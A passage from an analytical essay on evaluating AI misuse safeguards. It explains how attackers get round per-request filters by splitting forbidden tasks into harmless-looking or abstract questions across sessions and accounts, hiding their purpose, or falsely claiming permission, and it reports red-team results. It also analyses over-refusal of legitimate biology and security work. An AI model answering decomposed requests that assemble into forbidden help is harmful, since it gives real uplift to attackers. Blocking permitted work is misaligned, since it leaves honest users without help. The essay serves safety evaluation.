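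Experts disagreed about whether the model should have answered. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Review-Journal that some of the content was the kind a model should "just shut down". If she is right, a safeguard that checks individual requests could have caught it. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University saw nothing the soldier couldn't have found elsewhere. OpenAI took a similar position and added, in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), that ChatGPT had also warned against harmful or illegal activities.

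There is no sign that OpenAI noticed the questions before the explosion. After police identified the soldier, one of the company's investigators checked whether he had used ChatGPT, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). The local sheriff doubted that the questions could have raised any flags beforehand.

### Cases that come close to abstraction

The closest match is in Anthropic's September 2026 report. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons used Claude to write software, split the work across sessions, and hid its goals and the products the software was for. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. If the group asked for general-purpose software and adapted it to a weapon elsewhere, this would be abstraction-then-specification with the specification step outside the conversation.

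But the group may instead have asked for the weapon's own software and left out what it was for. That would hide the purpose without making the request general, as if our pupil had asked for a timetable of five "events" instead of five exams. Anthropic's description fits both. The company found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work and closed its accounts. It also noted that the people in its weapons-development cases already had relevant expertise, which they would need to apply a general answer.

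In another case in the report, a researcher who was redesigning toxins told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports, perhaps to keep the details from the reports' readers. This is the reverse of staged questioning, because the specific work came before the general description. Anthropic doesn't claim that this researcher intended harm.

The Hephaestus operators also preferred neutral words to openly aggressive ones, which removes an obvious warning sign. This is closer to disguise than to abstraction, because their agents were still carrying out specific steps against specific computer systems.

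To confirm a case, an investigator would need to find the general question and evidence that the person later applied the answer in a restricted field. Ideally, the investigator would also find some sign that the person chose the general form to avoid a refusal. In the case of the pupil with the coloured dots, the school might find the question in its chatbot's records and, in the pupil's bag, a list matching each dot to an exam. The school can search the records at any time, but it would need a reason to search the bag.

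Attackers may also have little need for abstraction now. It takes skill, while the Talos logs contain many cases where a false claim of permission was enough. That could change if providers make the easier methods less reliable.

### Providers publish what they catch

Published incidents are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is, because providers can report only what they detect. Suppose 100 pupils split the forbidden timetable into questions about exams, and another 100 ask about coloured dots and add the exam names by hand. If the school catches 30 of the first group and none of the second, its annual report will list 30 cases of splitting and none of abstraction, even though the two were equally common. The school would publish the same figures if 1,000 pupils had used the dots and it had still caught none of them.

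Even a larger collection of incidents has this problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or investigators had caught all of them, so the sample can't show how many others went unnoticed. Providers also choose which cases to describe in detail. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel.

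The provider did not filter the Talos logs, but they are still biased because they come from hackers who left their records exposed. More careful attackers are probably under-represented, and they may also be the most likely to hide their purpose from a model. In the Las Vegas case, police found the questions by working back from the explosion. Such investigations can uncover misuse that monitoring missed, but only after visible harm and only if investigators can recover the conversations.

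A provider can also choose which accounts to review based on who uses them rather than what they ask. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a review could find general questions that no classifier would flag. Reviewers would still have to work out what each answer was for, which might not be clear from the conversation.

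## What should a safety evaluation measure besides single requests?

A test can capture what published incidents miss, because the tester sets the task and knows the purpose of each question. Most tests make little use of this advantage because they score one reply at a time.

### How a standard test works

A standard test uses a list of harmful requests. The tester sends each one to the model, sometimes after altering it with a jailbreak, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. The judge can be a person, another language model or a simple program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". The attack success rate is the share of requests that got a harmful reply.

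Testers often try each request several times and count it as a success if any reply is harmful. If each reply has an independent probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one in *K* tries is

*1 − (1 − p)^K*

Suppose the school's chatbot prints a forbidden timetable one time in 100. A tester who asks once has a 1% chance of seeing it, and a tester who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Both can report their figure as the same chatbot's attack success rate.

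### When two rates can't be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often can't support the conclusions people draw from them. They say that for a comparison to be meaningful, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its own quantity accurately.

A safety evaluation should compare attacks using the same number of attempts. One jailbreak study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but it gave its own attack 392 replies per request and the rival only one. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

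Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repeating a request works without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2, an old model, 50 times, using a setting that made its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about as many tries, though a different judge scored the replies.

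Some of those 160 requests were not harmful. The list was meant to contain violations of AI companies' usage policies, but when Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were clearly allowed. A model that correctly answers the two allowed requests looks less safe as a result.

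The judge also makes mistakes. Let *h* be the true share of replies that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful replies the judge catches, and *w* the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

*ch + w(1 − h)*

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems. Half of each system's replies are harmful (*h* = 0.5), and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured rates of harmful replies are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% for the second system. A test report should therefore give the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, because overall accuracy can hide these differences.

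Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how large such effects can be. They tried eight attacks on three older open models, with 50 requests each. An attack based on translation scored 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when the judge was a language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies had only translated the request back into English. The study also used a trained classifier as a judge, and neither it nor the language model was consistently stricter than the other. The classifier gave another attack 0%, while the language model gave it 37.3%.

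The number of tries could also reverse a ranking. In a test on one model, an attack that rewrote requests could generate up to 25 replies per request, while an attack that used a fictional setting could generate only one. The rewriting attack won by 32 percentage points. When each could generate five, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points. The researchers had also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

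Finally, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. The model had given no harmful replies when each request was sent once, but over 100 tries the language-model judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's errors, which also accumulate over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100.

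A test of staged questions has the same problems with tries and judges. It uses several requests by design, so a fair comparison has to give ordinary jailbreaks the same number of requests. Brown and colleagues did this by allowing every attack 12 requests.

### How a model can score perfectly and still help

Even an accurate attack success rate for whole tasks says little about their parts. Suppose a tester has 100 forbidden tasks and the model refuses every one. Its attack success rate is 0%, the best possible score. Each task also breaks down into five component questions, and the model answers each of those 95% of the time. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting all five is

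*0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77*

The model therefore supplies every component for about 77 of the 100 tasks it refused.

Whether refusals are independent matters surprisingly little here. The model refuses 25 of the 500 component questions in the 100 tasks. It answers every question for 95 tasks if the refusals all fall on five tasks, and for 75 if they fall on 25 different tasks. If refusals are independent, it fully answers 77% of tasks on average. Letting the person reword each refused question once would raise that to almost 99%, if the second try also works 95% of the time.

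Even with an answer to every question, somebody still has to fit the answers together, and some may be wrong. If each answer is correct 90% of the time, only about 46 of the 100 tasks get five correct answers. But an attacker may not need all five. In the test by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 refused so many of the smaller questions that it would have answered all five less than 3% of the time, yet the answers it did give still helped.

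With abstraction-then-specification, there may be only one question to count. The school's chatbot would refuse to draw up a timetable but answer nearly every question about coloured dots. The tester has to count the timetables pupils end up with, because the number of answers would be almost no guide to that total.

### Choosing what to test

A test can cover more than the safeguard does. The school's filter may read one request at a time, but a tester can follow the pupil's work until the timetable is finished, including the part the pupil does by hand. The table compares five units a tester could score. "Whole system" here means the protected model with all its safeguards, plus the person and any other tools they have.

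| Unit | What a test can detect | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Whether the safeguard stops a task that someone states openly | Very little; a program can send and score thousands | Harmful replies to innocent-looking requests, and any task in parts |
| Exchange | Harmful help in a reply, even if its meaning depends on the request | A judge that understands the subject | Answers that become harmful only in combination |
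| Conversation | Gradual escalation, and a specification step inside the conversation | Simulated users and long transcripts to judge | Questions in other conversations, and work done by hand |
| Account | Parts of a task spread over one user's conversations | Realistic histories, most of them harmless, and rules for storing them | Other accounts, other companies, and work done by hand |
| Whole system | Whether the person finishes the task, by any route | Tasks with checkable results, a comparison group and many hours of work | Which safeguard failed, and tasks too dangerous or slow to attempt |

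Only the whole-system test can detect abstraction-then-specification when the specification step happens outside the conversation, but it is also the most expensive test. Trials with people, like the one by Hong and colleagues, also take so long that the models they test are soon out of date.

Testers can reduce the cost and the danger by using harmless tasks that they have told the model to refuse, as Nikolić and colleagues did with maths problems. For example, they could tell the model to refuse to make timetables, then measure how many more timetables a person or a weak model completes by asking it general questions. This would isolate the effect of abstraction, and a computer could check every timetable. The test wouldn't show how well the results apply to a dangerous field, where the important details may be harder to put into a general question.

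The conversation and exchange tests are still useful for finding the cause of a failure. If pupils finish far more timetables with the chatbot than without it, these tests can show the school whether the filter missed an open request, failed to take the earlier messages into account, or received nothing suspicious.

### What a good report should state

A report on the school's chatbot might read as follows. Testers chose 100 timetables that the chatbot refuses to draw up. They finished 20 using textbooks and an old chatbot, and 45 when they could also use the school's chatbot. They could send the school's chatbot up to 12 questions per timetable from two accounts. The school keeps records for 30 days but does not combine records from different accounts. In ten attempts, the monitor raised an alarm before the chatbot gave its last useful answer. In the same month, the monitor flagged three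 in every 1,000 honest pupils.

The baseline is the most important of these figures. Subtracting it gives a misuse uplift of 25 percentage points. If the testers had used only textbooks for the baseline and finished five, they would have attributed 40 points to the chatbot. The baseline should therefore include the best other tools an attacker could easily get, and the report should name them and give a date, since those tools keep improving.

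The details about records show which users the result applies to. If the school's test combined the chats within each account, the result wouldn't cover a pupil whose chats the school deletes immediately. An AI company would have to report separate results for customers with zero data retention, or at least state that its test didn't cover them. It should also state whether the testers could use several accounts, since someone could get around a limit of 12 questions by opening another account.

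An evaluation should also report which safeguards were switched on. A test of the model alone shows how well its training works, and a test with every filter running shows what a customer can get. One filter can make the second result look excellent, but that filter may not run on all traffic, as Anthropic found with its contractors' chats.

The number of tasks limits the precision of these measurements. With 45 successes in 100 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%. Finding no successes in 20 tasks does not show that the true rate is near zero, because a rate of 14% would produce that result about one time in 20.

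### From results to a safety case

None of these figures shows by itself whether a model is safe enough to release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, proposes a five-step plan for assessing safeguards in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why this is sufficient.

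For staged questions, the result of an evaluation depends mostly on the first step, setting the requirement. The school's chatbot meets a requirement to refuse forbidden requests, but it may fail a requirement that pupils must not be able to get a timetable much more easily with the chatbot than without it.

A safety case connects the evidence to such a requirement through a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who wants to show that a model with safeguards doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones that people can test. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards, and the developer uses the estimate to model how many misuse attempts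 the safeguards would prevent. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as a way to make test results useful for decisions.

The safety case depends on whether the testers tried the routes that real attackers would take. If they only looked for ways to make the model answer a whole request, they may report hundreds of hours for a task that someone could finish with a few permitted questions. The safety case would then overestimate the protection, even if all its measurements were correct.

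The example also assumes that the developer can notice a rising risk and respond before it crosses the threshold. The paper uses one month as a stand-in for the time a real developer would need. Monitoring can provide early warning when people reuse a known jailbreak, but not when they ask general questions and do the rest elsewhere. The developer would therefore have to repeat the whole-system test as models and attackers' tools improve.

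*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case. An inability case uses evidence that the model can't do the dangerous task, while a control case uses evidence that safeguards prevent misuse of a model that can. Staged questions weaken either case if it was tested only on the whole task. The model may fail that task but still supply the one part a person lacks, and safeguards that block a request for the whole task may allow requests for all its parts.

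### What developers test now

OpenAI no longer treats refusal as the main sign of safety. Yuan and colleagues compared o3, which was trained to refuse, with GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts and much more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. Counting refusals would have missed most of that improvement.

But this method still scores each reply separately. Five cautious overviews could each count as safe and together supply much of a forbidden answer. GPT-5.2's results in the experiment by Liao and colleagues illustrate this risk.

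The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's replies and actions comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI tested the model on difficult conversations drawn from real use, without its additional safeguards. It also tested conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. It ran these tests with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in every set.

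This is progress towards testing conversations and accounts. However, the warning signs in such conversations are about a person's state of mind or plans, and a pupil who asks about coloured dots gives no such signs. OpenAI has also trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. That protection would not apply to testers with fresh accounts or to a patient attacker who never triggered a flag.

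OpenAI also used automated attackers that adapt over several messages. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts, and the company reports results for different values of *n*. This standard is demanding, since a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would survive 100 of them only 37% of the time. Reporting results by *n* also accounts for differences in the number of attempts. But the scoring rewards harmless replies, so the model would pass even if an attacker collected five harmless parts and assembled them elsewhere.

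Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a more direct test of staged questions. Its standard tests use single requests and conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers towards harm. These tests run without the safeguards that protect the public version. For computer security, Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack the protected model. One group, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to complete security tasks with checkable results.

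The testers never completed a task with Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. The testers reported 11 possible failures. In one, the model had done something Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each complied with the policy, without revealing the target or the overall aim. Six of these ten attempts produced no working result, and the other four produced one only because a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

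In three of the four, the weaker model worked from general, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had written. This is close to abstraction-then-specification with the specification step done outside the protected model, and is a real counterpart to the five-question calculation, although the testers used several requests and the material was not necessarily abstract. In a separate test by the company Gray Swan, an automated attacker got useful information for only two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different, but a reader who saw only the Gray Swan result would not suspect the other.

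Anthropic plays down the four successes because they were specific to their tasks, took a lot of manual work and depended on the second model. It expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided. That may be right, but it is untested. To check it, the testers would have had to give the weaker model the same tasks without Fable 5.1's material, which is the comparison Russinovich and colleagues made.

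The same gap affects the card's broader claim that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic based this claim on its tests of cybersecurity ability, where Fable 5.1's filters fired consistently. When the filters flag a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. This reasoning is reasonable for tasks submitted whole, but it doesn't cover the split sessions, in which Fable 5.1 produced the material itself.

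Anthropic has a suitable scale for reporting such a comparison. It rates jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools (essentially misuse uplift), how many different tasks they work on, how much effort they need and how easily someone could find them. Anthropic's internal test is also closer to a whole-system test than a list of requests is, because an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the protected model and succeeds only if a program confirms that it reached its goal. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as its predecessor, Fable 5.

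### The case for testing single requests

Developers should keep using single-request tests alongside wider ones. A developer can run thousands of single requests on every new version of a model and see within hours whether something has got worse. The requests stay the same, so other people can repeat the test. A trial with many people or many accounts changes each time, costs far more and has a wide margin of error.

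Single-request tests remain essential, because attackers don't need to split up a forbidden task or make it abstract if the model will answer it whole. Judging by the logs that Cisco Talos analysed, many attackers still succeed with a direct request and a false claim of permission. Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 card that the underlying model gave undesirable replies to harmful single requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's recent models did, a change that single-request tests are well suited to catch.

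Another objection is that much abstract knowledge is public. A chatbot that refused to explain graph colouring would protect nothing, because textbooks teach it. This is true, and it is a reason to measure uplift, since with a proper baseline, information that textbooks already provide adds none. It is also a strong reason not to score general answers as failures, because counting answered component questions would make the chatbot look dangerous for teaching ordinary mathematics.

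It doesn't settle every case, because a model may still save time or solve a problem that no textbook works through. The test can measure this too if the comparison group has enough time and good enough sources.

The most serious worry is that developers would respond to poor results by making models refuse general questions. In the toy calculation, the model would have to refuse about 37% of component questions to reduce the share of tasks with all five answers from 77% to 10%. Students and engineers ask the same questions, and an honest project that needed five answers would be refused at least once 90% of the time. This is a simple case of the trade-off that Glukhov and colleagues proved for any safeguard that limits leakage.

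A developer can respond to a poor result on a whole-system test without adding refusals. It could link records within an account, restrict the most detailed answers to vetted users, or decide that the uplift is small enough to accept. Anthropic already divides access this way. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and organisations with beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply for the version with fewer restrictions.

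### How often do safeguards refuse honest users?

Safeguards on single requests already block a good deal of legitimate work, though how much depends on what one counts. Anthropic said at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In most of those cases, the user got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal.

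Outside testers saw higher rates. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

An overall refusal rate can be accurate and still hide harm to the people who most need dual-use information. If 4% of sessions concern biology and the safeguards stop all of those and no others, the overall rate is only 4%, but biologists can't use the model for their work at all. Developers should therefore report refusals separately for each field. They should also report how many refusals were mistaken, because some may have been justified.

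Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Safety reports could also publish both, because a fallback answer may be good enough for a student but useless to a specialist.

The rates can also change quickly. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, with the largest benefits for everyday health and educational questions. An 85% reduction would turn 20 fallbacks in 1,000 sessions into three, or 200 into 30, so readers need to know the starting rate. They also need to know whether the safeguards still catch as many harmful requests, because a company can reduce false alarms by making a filter less sensitive.

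By September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive security work than Fable 5, but still more than Claude Opus 5, because Fable 5.1's abilities called for a wider safety margin. Anthropic had said Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on harmless requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones than its predecessors. So at least some blocking of harmless requests comes from imperfect training and filters, which developers can improve.

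Tests of single requests can miss over-refusal just as they miss misuse, because honest people also work through several questions. A model that answers 95% of individual questions will answer all five in an honest five-question project only 77% of the time. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic, a researcher who sent 2,000 unrelated queries a year would have about a 63% chance of being refused at least once, and probably a much higher chance in a sensitive field. Developers could measure over-refusal by following honest projects from start to finish and counting how many people had to give up, find another tool or apply for special access.
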